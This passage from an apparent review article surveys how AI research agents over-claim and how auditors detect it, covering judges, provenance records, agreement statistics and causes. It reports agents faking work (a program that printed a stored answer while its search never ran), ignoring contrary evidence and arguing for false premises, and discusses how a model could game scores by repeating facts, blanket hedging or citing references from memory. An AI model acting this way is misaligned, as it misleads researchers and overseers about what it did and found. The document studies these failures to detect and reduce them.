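None of these methods can show whether an agent ran the analysis it describes. The judge in AutoResearchEval can check this because it reads the code, logs and data files as well as the report, and can run code itself. It works through each stage of the research in turn.

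*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* includes a case that shows why the judge needs this access. An agent had to search for the arrangement of a quantum computer's error correction that produced the fewest errors. Its program contained a real search but ran it only when a particular setting was turned on. The grading software never turned it on, so the program wrote out a stored answer instead. Neither skimming the code nor running the program would have revealed the problem, because the search was in the code and the output was the expected answer. The judge had to work out which part of the code actually ran.

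*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, an auditing system that combines reading and running. Suppose an agent analyses patient records and reports, "After adjusting for age and kidney function, patients on statins had a 20% lower rate of death." ReAgent would first turn this claim into a "claim contract", a structured record of the dataset, the method, the settings, the reported result and where the claim appears in the report.

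ReAgent then looks for the code that corresponds to each item. If the statistical model includes age but not kidney function, the code contradicts the description. ReAgent also looks for faults such as results typed directly into the program, methods that the code never uses, and artificial data in place of the dataset named in the report.

Next, ReAgent runs the analysis. It can fix small problems such as a wrong file path, but it is not allowed to change the method. It then records the result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. In the statin example, the code might well return the same 20%. That would confirm the number, but finding the missing adjustment would require reading the code.

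Neither step would show that the sentence "Statins save lives" goes too far. The data are observational, so confounding could explain the difference even if the agent calculated and described it correctly. ReAgent checks whether the report matches the code and results. The AutoResearchEval judge also looks for exaggerated findings and omitted limitations.

Both methods require access to a project's files. Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects by automated research agents and had to exclude 92. Three had no report, 10 had no code, and 79 relied on data or trained models that were unavailable. Shen and colleagues classed the excluded projects as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. The excluded share could be higher in medicine, where privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing patient records.

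### Recording the links

An auditor who checks a finished report has to reconstruct which evidence led to which claim, unless the agent recorded those links as it worked. Ordinary logs list the searches and programs an agent ran, but not its reason for citing a paper in support of a claim.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose recording the sources, reasoning steps and final claims as a network with labelled links. A link can show that one item supports, contradicts, refines or depends on another. Each "supports" link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first item implies the second.

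Their Auditable Autonomous Research standard uses four measures:

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
- Provenance soundness = citations whose support score exceeds a threshold / all citations
- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report mentions / all conflicts between its sources
- Audit effort = the average number of minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim

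Suppose a report on early HIV treatment makes five claims, four of which have a complete path to a source. Its coverage is 4/5 = 0.80. Three of its six citations pass the threshold for support, so its soundness is 3/6 = 0.50. Its sources conflict on two points and it mentions one of these conflicts, so its transparency is 1/2 = 0.50. If an expert needs 4, 6 and 11 minutes to check three sample claims, the audit effort is the mean, 7 minutes.

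High coverage is easy to achieve because an agent can link every sentence to some paper. Soundness is closer to a test for over-claiming, but it depends on the threshold. If the support score for "X reduces deaths" is 0.6 based on the small trial, the claim passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. Rasheed and colleagues leave each field to choose its own threshold, so medical researchers would have to decide how much support an unqualified "reduces" requires.

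Contradiction transparency measures whether an agent reports conflicts between its sources, which a citation check ignores, but someone has to find all the conflicts before counting them. The measure also covers only the sources in the record, so an agent that never retrieved the second HIV study would have no conflict to report.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the proposed standard with a constructed example in which a report without a record scores badly and one with a full record scores perfectly. Nobody has yet shown that agents with better scores over-claim less. Audit effort may be the most practical of the four measures, because it reflects whether a busy reader is likely to check at all.

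### Listing the expected caveats

A missing caveat leaves no sentence to check, so the detector needs a list of the caveats a sound report should contain. It can then check the report for each one, but it can't detect the absence of a caveat that isn't on the list.

A systematic review is the best source of caveats when one exists. In SciConBench, for example, a developer could separate the Cochrane reviewers' caveats from their findings and report recall for the caveats alone.

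A GRADE assessment gives a more direct list of expected caveats, since each reason for lowering the rating could become one. In meta-pipe, each outcome gets a judgement, with an explanation, on all five of GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty, and a person reviews these judgements. For drug X, the assessment would record imprecision, and the detector would check whether the agent's conclusion says that the trial was too small to rule out an increase in deaths. Lin and Yeh's system already has both parts, but they do not connect them in this way.

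When no review or assessment is available, a skeptic agent can draw up a list of objections from the cited papers. Singha Roy and colleagues found some evidence that the material their two agents collect is useful. They gave it to two models to use in revising their own reports, and GPT-5 scored the revisions against criteria written by experts. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 points when they revised without the material. The criteria cover the general quality of a report, and the models received supporting evidence as well as objections, so the gain cannot be attributed to the objections alone.

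Peer reviews are another source of known weaknesses, since reviewers often name ones that the authors left out. An agent may already list the flaws in its own analysis when it does a final review of its work, as in AutoResearchEval. Software could compare that review with the abstract and flag the mismatch for correction whenever a flaw appears in only one of them.

A skeptic agent told to find limitations will usually find some, and listing them all in a report would make the important ones hard to notice. Someone still has to pick out the caveats that would change a reader's conclusion.

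### The methods side by side

| Method | Evidence it needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into facts and labelling each | A systematic review or other trusted reference, or a search that finds the right papers | Reversed effects, invented numbers, wrong populations or outcomes | Hedges lost in splitting, false links between true facts, misleading overall impressions |
| Comparing strength with the source | The source's own wording | Associations turned into causes, dropped hedges, early findings presented as settled | Spin copied from the source |
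| Comparing an abstract with the paper's results (*RIGOURATE*) | The full paper | Claims in the abstract that go beyond the results | Flaws that the paper does not reveal, conflicting studies |
| Searching for support and objections (Singha Roy and colleagues) | The full text of every cited document | Conflicts and conditions left out of a conclusion, untested combinations | Studies that the agent did not cite |
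| Scanning for phrases (Lin and Yeh) | The text, plus study designs and statistics for some rules | Listed wording, such as causal verbs for observational data | Bold claims in unlisted words |
| Judging the report with its files (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*) | Code, logs, data and report | Work that the agent never did, hidden failures, conclusions that its files contradict | Problems that left no trace in the files |
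| Reading and re-running the code (Shen and colleagues) | Working code and accessible data | Methods that differ from the description, numbers that the code does not produce | Overinterpretation of a correct result |
| Recording links to evidence (Rasheed and colleagues) | A record that the agent keeps as it works | Claims without a source, weak citations, unreported conflicts | Weak studies cited accurately, studies the agent never retrieved |
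| Checking a list of expected caveats | A review, a GRADE assessment, peer reviews or a skeptic agent's findings | Missing caveats | Caveats that nobody put on the list |

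## How far can the detectors be trusted?

Most reported error rates for agents come from LLM judges, which also make mistakes. To check the judges, researchers ask people to label a sample of the same claims, or ask a second model to repeat the grading, and then measure how often the two sets of labels agree. The table gives the main results as Cohen's kappa.

| Question | Raters compared | Sample | Kappa |
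|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Cochrane review support this fact? (Jung and colleagues) | Two doctors | About 120 facts | 0.52 |
| | Judge and each doctor (average) | Same facts | 0.51 |
| Does the agent's conclusion cover this fact? (Jung and colleagues) | Two doctors | About 115 facts | 0.66 |
| | Judge and each doctor (average) | Same facts | 0.70 |
| Is this a wrong-paper citation? (Jeong) | Two LLM judges | 118 citations | 0.755 |
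| | Non-expert reader and GLM-5.1 | 50 citations | 0.29 |
| | Non-expert reader and Opus 4.7 | Same 50 | 0.51 |
| Which of 45 faults does this run contain? (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*) | Experts and a judge that reads all the files | 50 runs | 0.75 |
| | Experts and a judge that reads only the transcript | Same 50 | 0.53 |
| Does this paper meet each integrity criterion? (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Two LLM judges | 30 papers | 0.38 |
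| Do the agent's files support this number? (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Two annotators | 48 numbers | 0.89 |

### Disagreement between experts

The two doctors who checked facts for SciConBench agreed on 69% of the facts when they labelled each one as supported, not supported or contradicted. They agreed on 83% when they only had to say whether an agent's conclusion covered one of the reviewers' facts. The second task is easier because it has two answers instead of three, and the doctor has to search a paragraph instead of a whole review.

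Two careful readers can easily disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Suppose an agent reads in a review that drug X "may reduce deaths among inpatients over 65" and writes that X "lowers mortality in older inpatients". One doctor accepts the sentence because the drug, the patients and the direction of the effect all match, while another rejects it because it leaves out "may". Both understand the review, but they disagree about how much a paraphrase can strengthen a claim, and detecting over-claims requires deciding this. Doctors can also disagree about whether two differently named outcomes are the same.

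The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, agreed with one doctor on 71% of the facts and with the other on 68%, about as often as the two doctors agreed with each other. It also passed a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. These results justify using the judge instead of a doctor to compare agents over thousands of facts, but individual verdicts are still not dependable, since even a second doctor would change about three labels in ten.

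A third doctor settled the disagreements to produce a final set of labels. Against these labels, the judge had a macro-F1 of 0.84 for support and 0.87 for coverage. Those scores are probably slightly too high, because Jung and colleagues tried three models with various prompts and settings and kept whichever did best on the same facts. The set also contained only 19 contradicted facts, so missing just one lowered the judge's measured detection rate by more than five percentage points.

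Some errors arise before the judge evaluates any claims, when software breaks text into atomic facts. Doctors checked 469 of these facts against the sentences they came from and found 3.6% unfaithful. At that rate, the software would distort about two of the 53 facts in an average GPT-5.1 conclusion.

Annotators agree more when the question is narrower. When they judged whether a number in a paper came from the right result file, their kappa was 0.75, and it rose to 0.89 after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. The same annotator relabelled 20 other numbers without seeing the original labels, and gave five of them a different label.

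The experts behind AutoResearchEval reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another, but only after five rounds of labelling a sample of 50 runs and rewriting the fault definitions. New experts applying the finished definitions to new runs might agree less. The judge's 0.75 comes from the same 50 runs, so it may also be a little high.

### Agreement and accuracy

Two judges may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. If two models count any paper on the right topic as support, they will agree perfectly, and both will accept the claim that coffee prevents strokes even when the cited study found only an association.

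OpenBioRQ's wrong-paper rate depends on this distinction. GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 agreed well on which citations were to the wrong paper. A non-expert author then labelled 50 of the citations from titles and abstracts, without seeing the models' verdicts. The author marked 6 as wrong, GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Opus 4.7 marked 11. Each model flagged five of the author's six. GLM-5.1 also flagged 13 citations that the author had accepted, and Opus 4.7 flagged 6.

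The values 0.29 and 0.51 come from these counts. GLM-5.1 and the author agreed on 36 of the 50 citations, or 72%, when chance alone would give 60.6%:

kappa = (0.72 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.29

For Opus 4.7, the agreement was 43 of 50, which gives 0.51.

Jeong offers two explanations for the gap. The models may flag borderline citations too readily, which would put the true wrong-paper rate below the 15.9% that GLM-5.1 found. Or the non-expert may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic, in which case an expert would flag more. Only readers with medical training could settle this. The five citations that all three flagged were clear mismatches, such as a paper on environmental chemistry cited for a claim about myeloma, a blood cancer. So wrong-paper citations do occur, but the check doesn't establish how common they are.

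The choice of sample also partly explains why the other two values are lower than 0.755. Jeong chose the 50 citations to include many wrong-paper verdicts and many on which the models disagreed. GLM-5.1 flagged 18 of them and Opus 4.7 flagged 11, so the kappa between the two models on these citations could be at most 0.67.

A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat GPT-6 Astra's integrity audit on 30 papers written by agents. When either judge audited a paper more than once, it gave the same verdict on at least 93% of the criteria. But Astra passed 6 of the 30 papers and Opus passed 12, and they disagreed about 8, so one of them was wrong about each of those. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rates,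 though 30 papers are too few to be sure of it. Opus was most lenient towards the agents built on Anthropic's models, but this could be chance.

Jeong made judges more consistent by having them score answers against checklists fixed in advance instead of on broad qualities. The rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82, where 1 means that two judges put the answers in the same order. But a language model wrote the checklists, and Jeong has not yet compared the judges' scores with those of medical experts. If a checklist leaves out an important caveat, both judges will overlook it and still agree. A rank correlation also doesn't reflect differences in strictness. If one judge scored every answer 0.2 lower than the other, the correlation would still be 1, although that judge would pass fewer answers.

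Changing the judge had little effect on overall pass rates. When Opus 4.7 regraded 2,498 answers, no model's pass rate moved by more than 4.1 percentage points. Pass-or-fail results for individual answers were less consistent between judges, with a kappa of 0.65. The models' answers also vary between runs. When Jeong reran three models on the same questions five days later, 78% to 81% of the pass-or-fail results stayed the same. Researchers can therefore use OpenBioRQ to compare models, but a single failed question is weak evidence about a model.

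Agreement is more informative when the two methods work differently and someone has checked the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their word-matching software with an LLM verifier on 129 hand-labelled numbers. They found that 89% of the numbers each method accepted on its own were traceable, compared with 51 of the 52 that both accepted. Requiring both methods to accept a number reduced coverage, because only 54% of the traceable numbers passed both.

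### Evidence the judge never sees

A judge that reads only an abstract may flag a sound sentence because the supporting detail is in a table in the full paper, or pass an over-claim because the abstract contains the same spin. Jeong's check against the full text gave a wrong-paper rate close to the one from abstracts, but it covered only 149 citations, so the true full-text rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. Similar overall rates also don't show that the same citations failed both checks, because wrongly flagged and wrongly passed citations would cancel out.

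Some of the disagreement between the judge and the doctors in SciConBench may have arisen because only the doctors could read the whole review.

AutoResearchEval compared a judge that had access to all the files with one that read only the transcript. The judge with the files found 81% of the faults that the experts had marked, and 85% of its flags were right. The transcript-only judge found 64%, and 70% of its flags were right. The files probably account for much of the improvement, because some faults show only in the code. But the first judge could also run code, followed a detailed rubric and had to redo weak analyses, while the second answered in a single step.

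An LLM judge may accept unsupported claims even when it has the right evidence. The LLM verifier was given the same extracts from the files as the human annotators, but it still accepted 19 of the 53 numbers that the first annotator had found unsupported. A detector with this weakness would understate how often agents over-claim.

### Rare over-claims and false alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of over-claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it does not flag. Whether a user can trust a flag depends on both figures and on how common over-claims are in the text.

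Suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and checks 1,000 claims.

| | 10% are over-claims | 50% are over-claims |
|---|---|---|
| Over-claims flagged | 80 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Sound claims flagged | 90 of 900 | 50 of 500 |
| All flags | 170 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 89% |

When 10% of claims are over-claims, the detector flags 17% of claims, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. In a set of 1,000 claims, an editor who softened every flagged sentence would weaken 90 sound claims to fix 80 bad ones. When half the claims are over-claims, the detector flags slightly too few (45%), but about 89% of its flags are correct. A team that tests a detector on an even mix of good and bad claims will therefore underestimate the share of flags that are false alarms when the detector is used on a careful agent, which rarely over-claims.

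The mix of claims also changes kappa. This detector's kappa against the true labels would be 0.70 on the even mixture and 0.53 on the one with 10% over-claims, although its accuracy on each kind of claim is the same in both. Kappas from different studies therefore can't be used to rank detectors.

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct the reported rate, using a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

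True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first case, that gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.10, which is the true rate. The formula corrects the overall rate but does not identify which flags are wrong.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the figures used in it. Suppose the team estimated the specificity from 100 sound claims, of which the detector cleared 90. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 15%. When errors are rare, small changes in specificity have a large effect on the corrected rate, so it is worth spending most of the labelling effort on sound claims.

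Contradicted facts are rare in SciConBench, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most of the judge's marks wrong. The judge marked 4.5% of GPT-5.1's facts as contradicted. If it caught 80% of real contradictions and wrongly marked 3% of the other facts (both figures are invented for illustration), only about 2% of the facts would really be contradicted, and about two thirds of the marks would be wrong. In the doctors' labelled set, 15% of the facts were contradicted, so with the same error rates a mark there would be more likely to be right.

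When the measured rate is high, correcting for the judge's errors can raise it further. The judge in AutoResearchEval marked 78% of runs as over-claiming. Its published precision and recall imply an average sensitivity of about 81% and specificity of about 96% across all 45 faults, which would put the corrected rate at 96%. But these averages may not hold for over-claims. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* notes that faults that leave a concrete trace are easier to judge than those that call for interpretation, and the judge's quota of problems favored flagging sound runs. If the judge caught 95% of over-claiming runs but cleared only half of the sound ones, the true rate would be 62%. Neither corrected figure is reliable enough to quote until someone measures the judge's errors on over-claims alone.

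A judge may also make more mistakes on one agent's writing than on another's, which would bias comparisons between them. An analysis of the SciConBench judge found that it sometimes failed to recognise two clinical terms as synonyms, which could penalise an agent that paraphrases freely. Suppose 10% of each agent's claims are unsupported and the judge catches 80% of these, but it wrongly flags 10% of one agent's supported claims and 15% of the other's. It would report over-claiming rates of 17% and 21.5%. Testing on more questions would narrow the confidence intervals around these rates but would not remove the false difference between them.

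### Outdated and cautious references

A fact that SciConBench marks as contradicted may be correct if the Cochrane review is out of date. Suppose reviewers combined three small trials of a drug and concluded that it doesn't prevent strokes, but a later trial with 10,000 patients found that it does. An agent that correctly reports the later trial would contradict the review.

Jung and colleagues reply that Cochrane recommends updating the literature about every two years and withdraws reviews that are too far out of date, and that earlier research found few updated reviews changed their conclusions. They also tested agents only on recent reviews. The 268 in the first test were less than a year old when the team assembled the set, so new trials had little time to overturn them. The clean-room rule also hid anything newer than the review, so outdated reviews can't explain much of the agents'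 poor performance under that rule.

Newer evidence may still account for a few of the contradictions from OpenEvidence and Google's products, which worked without any date limit. Reviewers stop searching before they publish, so an agent could find a trial that came out between the search and the review's publication. Newer evidence would be a much bigger problem for a developer who ran all 9,214 questions, because some come from reviews nearly 30 years old. The finding that updates rarely change conclusions applies only to reviews that were updated.

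Sampling recent reviews does not correct for differences in how cautious reviewers are. Reviewers of the drug X trial could reasonably write either "may reduce deaths" or "probably reduces deaths", so whether an agent that wrote "probably" was over-claiming would depend on which reviewers it was compared with. Jung and colleagues accept that Cochrane reviews are products of human judgement and may favour Western clinical research practices.

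A grader can allow for strict reviewers by recording how many GRADE levels separate the agent's certainty rating from theirs. A one-level difference is weak evidence of an over-claim. Gemini 3 Pro's answer on the DASH diet was at least two levels more certain than the reviewers' rating, a gap that strictness is much less likely to explain.

Judges that compare a report with the agent's own code and data avoid the problem of outdated evidence, because those files record what the agent did, and that doesn't change.

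### Higher scores without better claims

A developer who trains or selects models on one of these scores may get a model that scores better without being more accurate. For example, the simplest way to lower the share of conclusions with at least one contradicted fact is to write less. If each fact had an independent 4.5% chance of contradicting the review, cutting conclusions from 53 facts to 10 would lower that share from 91% to 37%.

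F1 offers some protection against very short answers, because they have low recall. An agent that states one correct fact out of the reviewers' ten has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, so its F1 is 0.18. Padding an answer doesn't raise F1 much either. Jung and colleagues found that longer conclusions generally had higher recall but lower precision. In the clean room, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.294 and a recall of 0.408, while o4-mini-deep-research had a precision of 0.467 and a recall of 0.298. Their F1 scores were almost the same.

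Repeating supported facts could raise the score more effectively, because the software removes repeated facts only within a sentence. In the earlier example, the conclusion had 10 facts, 5 of them supported and 2 contradicted, and an F1 of 0.39. If the agent restates the 5 supported facts in new sentences, its precision rises from 0.40 to (10/15) × (13/15) = 0.58 and its F1 to 0.45. No tested agent shows signs of doing this, but a model trained to maximise the score might learn to.

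An agent can also raise its score by hedging every finding. Suppose reviewers state four findings firmly and six with "may", and an agent gets the direction of all ten right but can't tell strong evidence from weak. The judge counts a finding as right only if its strength matches too. If the agent states everything firmly, it gets four findings right and an F1 of 0.40. If it adds "may" to everything, it gets six right and an F1 of 0.60, though it is no better at judging the evidence. Reporting the score for firmly stated findings separately would reveal this, because the hedging agent would match none of them.

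Jeong argues that OpenBioRQ's checklists resist hedging, because an evasive answer doesn't mention the required facts or cite evidence. This holds for vague answers, but an answer made up only of specific caveats can pass. On the checklist about the glymphatic system and Alzheimer's disease, an answer that says only that the question is open and needs more research scores 5/18 = 0.28 for avoiding both prohibited claims. With half credit for each of the two caveats, it would still score only 0.44 and fail. An answer that gives only the two specific caveats scores 11/18 = 0.61 and passes without naming a mechanism or citing a paper.

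Acknowledging uncertainty would at least be honest, but models don't seem to do it. On the hardest questions, GLM-5.1 earned only 5.5% of the available credit for doing so.

Credit for citing real evidence is more doubtful. GLM-5.1 received 17.1% of this credit when it could search the literature and 19.3% when it could not. The checklist judge reads the answer and the record of tool calls, so it can check that a citation is present, but it doesn't open the cited paper. A model could therefore get the credit by adding a plausible reference from memory.

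## Why do agents over-claim, and what reduces it?

Developers who want to reduce over-claiming need to know what causes it, because an agent can score better by adding "may" to every sentence without judging evidence any better. The most convincing evidence about causes comes from experiments that change only one thing, such as the prompt or the data. Researchers have run such experiments on false premises supplied by users, models' prior knowledge, and some aspects of models' failure to revise a conclusion. Explanations based on training or compression still rest on inference.

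### Training and compression

Models learn from published papers, and spin is common in reports of trials whose primary outcome was not significant. A model could therefore learn to follow a weak result with an upbeat conclusion. The evidence for this is thin. When DeepSeek V3 concluded that methylphenidate reduces fatigue, its input included the study's misleading comparison, so it could have made the mistake even without spin in its training data. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on original abstracts and another on the same abstracts with the spin removed, then compare the conclusions they write from the same results.

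Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a model learns to give confident or agreeable answers if raters prefer them. *PseudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of pseudoscientific claims, cites earlier studies that link this training to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Its own experiments did not alter any model's training. Sycophancy would explain only some over-claims, because agents overstate trials even when the user has expressed no opinion.

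Compression may be a third cause, since a short summary leaves less room for qualifications. But short expert-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not contain generalised claims significantly more often than the original articles, so brevity does not necessarily lead to overstatement. Agents also over-claim in full-length papers. Asking one model to summarise the same trials at several lengths would show how much compression affects over-claiming.

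### A premise to defend

Users often give an agent a claim and ask it to argue for it. PseudoBench tested seven agents on 200 pseudoscientific claims with supposed evidence, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. Each agent was instructed to plan a study, carry it out and write a paper supporting the claim. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and one on Claude Opus 4.7. None refused outright more than 4% of the time.

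An LLM judge scored each paper from 0 to 100 on its quality as a paper, its alignment with the claim and its persuasiveness. The headline measure combines the three:

Resistance = 100 − (quality + alignment + persuasiveness) / 3

The best agent scored 27.4. Good presentation lowers this score, so it isn't the share of claims the agent rejected. A paper that refuted the claim would score only 67 if it received full marks for quality and none for alignment or persuasiveness.

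In a second experiment, the developers gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the same 200 claims with a neutral prompt instead of an instruction to defend them. The share of papers that rejected or thoroughly weakened the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%, while the quality of the papers barely changed. Much of the problem therefore came from the instruction. The instruction does not explain the 51.5% of papers that still did not reject or thoroughly weaken the claim, although some of them may have partly weakened it, since only the lowest of five scores for preserving the claim counted as a rejection.

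None of the claims tested was medical. The agents preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully than claims about mathematics or mysticism, and *PseudoBench* suggests that false claims are harder to resist when they look scientific. An untested guess is that agents might find a plausible but false medical premise even harder to resist, for instance when a drug company asks an agent to explain why its product prevents strokes when it does not.

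### Prior knowledge against the data

The premise can also come from the agent. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this on 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. They made versions of each dataset with the evidence for the correct answer intact, missing or reversed, and ran the same agents on all of them.

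In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway. The answer is biologically correct, but the dataset no longer supports it, so a report that presented it as a finding from these data would be over-claiming.

Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of the time did they answer correctly and also respond properly both when the evidence was removed and when it was reversed. When the evidence was missing, the agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed the data in 61% of runs.

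To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The agents then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names. The data were as hard to analyse as before, so the agents had already been able to interpret the evidence. This is the clearest test of a cause discussed here, though removing the names also removes other cues about the biology.

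When one dataset contradicts decades of research, an agent can reasonably keep the established answer, but readers need to know about the conflict. Most agents that kept the answer never mentioned it, and the benchmark's scoring gives them no reason to. When the evidence was reversed, the answer key stayed the same, so runs that followed the data scored below runs that ignored them in nearly nine in ten comparisons. Training agents on such scores could reward recall over attention to the data.

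### Failure to revise a conclusion

Agents often produce evidence against their own hypotheses and then fail to use it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in chemistry, materials science and electronics. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the team labelled each step in 619 of the tasks. In 68% the agent ignored evidence at least once, in 53% it made a claim without testing it, and in 26% it changed its mind after a contrary result. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan."

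The 26% is a share of all the labelled runs, including any in which the first hypothesis was right or no contrary result appeared, so agents did not necessarily dismiss contrary evidence in the other 74%. The three models tested, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also labelled the runs.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to correct the behaviour by inserting steps from earlier successful runs into an agent's history. One or two steps were enough in routine computing tasks. In tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution, so a bad start doesn't fully explain the failure.

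Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, looked for the step where agents' reasoning fails. They built artificial networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault, and asked agents to experiment, name the fault and then restore the network to health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly identified the fault in only 55%. A treatment can work without revealing the cause, so an agent that reports a cause because its treatment worked is over-claiming.

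Seven models worked on 60 networks in all. For 43 of these, an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, and agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent ran three experiments whose results all counted against its favoured gene, ran 14 more, and then concluded that gene was at fault.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same records of finished experiments, with different amounts of help:

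| Help given with the record | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes and the result each one predicts | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Two possible causes only | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| None | 0.37 to 0.77 |

The models could find the decisive result and interpret it if someone told them what each explanation predicted, but they struggled to work out the predictions themselves. When two causes predicted almost the same outcome, most models picked the one whose prediction was closer to the result instead of saying that the experiment was uninformative. Researchers make the same mistake when they prefer one treatment because of a difference that chance could explain.

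*Position* (Eulig, 2026) describes a related pattern, "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", in which an agent's result holds up on its own data, but the agent gives an explanation that contradicts those data or extends it to conditions nobody has tested. Eulig gave agents a simulated light detector and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. The pattern appeared in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. One Gemini model argued that light from electrons always arrives more spread out in time than light from muons, although its own results showed the opposite at two of the three distances it tested.

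In five of the Claude runs, the prompt included a false statement about the physics, which all five agents rejected once they had the data. One of them then defended its own choice of measurement with three claims that its tables contradicted. An agent can evidently use data to correct one belief and, in the same report, miss that the data contradict another. Eulig coded the runs alone and presents them as proof that the pattern exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

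### Prompts and permission to abstain

Improving the prompt is the easiest remedy, but general instructions to be accurate can backfire, as they did with summaries of medical abstracts. Zhang and Li got better results with a more specific change, adding "the provided data are insufficient" to the possible answers. This more than halved how often the agents still chose the original answer after the evidence was removed. Accuracy on the intact data did not change, so the agents were not using the new option to avoid questions they could answer. The option did not help when the evidence was reversed, where the data did support a definite answer.

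Eulig tried a five-step procedure that required agents to plan, run the simulation, refine their plots, ask what could be wrong and only then conclude. With Claude, the wrong-mechanism pattern appeared in 3 of 5 runs without the procedure and 0 of 5 with it. With the Gemini models, it appeared in 0 of 2 runs without the procedure and 2 of 2 with it. Chance could explain either difference. The procedure also fixed the distances that agents had to test, so even a real improvement might have come from better data rather than self-criticism.

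Eulig also proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction and testing it under conditions the agent did not use to support it. If an agent says that a blood marker predicts relapse in all patients with a disease, someone would test that claim at a hospital whose records were not used in the analysis. This check caught four of the seven faulty explanations. Catching the other three required a comparison with a measure already known to work, and a new discovery would have no such measure. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the faults, so it is unknown how well they would catch new ones.

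### Recording evidence as claims form

Software can also make an agent keep track of what its results imply. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent left to plan for itself went from hypotheses to tests, results and new hypotheses without stating what it now believed. Under a protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, the agent both raised and lowered its confidence. But it assigned those confidence levels itself, so the changes don't show that its beliefs became more accurate.

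Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, give an agent a dataset with no question and ask it to find something worth claiming. Their system, StatefulDiscovery, keeps a written record of patterns, rival hypotheses, results and the current status of each claim. The agent repeats a cycle:

1. It chooses a pattern to investigate, or drops one that looks like an artefact.
2. It writes down a main hypothesis, alternatives and checks for errors in the data.
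3. It runs analyses that could tell these apart.
4. It marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive, and decides how strongly to word the claim.

In one example, reading faster seemed to reduce accuracy more for dyslexic readers than for others. The effect was statistically significant, and differences between the pages did not explain it, but a resampling check was inconclusive. The agent recorded the claim as partially supported and worded it cautiously.

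Chen and colleagues tested the system on 40 datasets, 21 of them from a computational biology benchmark. An LLM judge scored each claim from 1 to 5 on how well the analysis supported it and how much it added to a simple first look at the data. They also tested versions of the system with some parts removed.

| Version | Claims | Mean support | Mean value | Claims scoring 4 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
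| Plain agent | 381 | 4.22 | 2.47 | 47 (12.3%) |
| With rival hypotheses | 277 | 3.18 | 3.23 | 62 (22.4%) |
| Plus a review of the evidence | 142 | 3.63 | 3.11 | 38 (26.8%) |
| Full system | 261 | 3.76 | 3.09 | 64 (24.5%) |
| Full system without the written record | 184 | 3.11 | 3.27 | 24 (13.0%) |

The full system doubled the share of claims that were both well supported and worth making. But its average claim had weaker support than the plain agent's, so it would not suit someone who only wants to reduce over-claiming. Looking for explanations led the agent to make bolder claims, and the later stages recovered only part of the lost support. The last two rows give the best evidence that the written record itself helps, because removing it lowered mean support by 0.65 points. Each row is a separate set of runs with one model, Qwen3.5-plus, and stronger models might need the record less.

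### Fixed rules for what an agent may report

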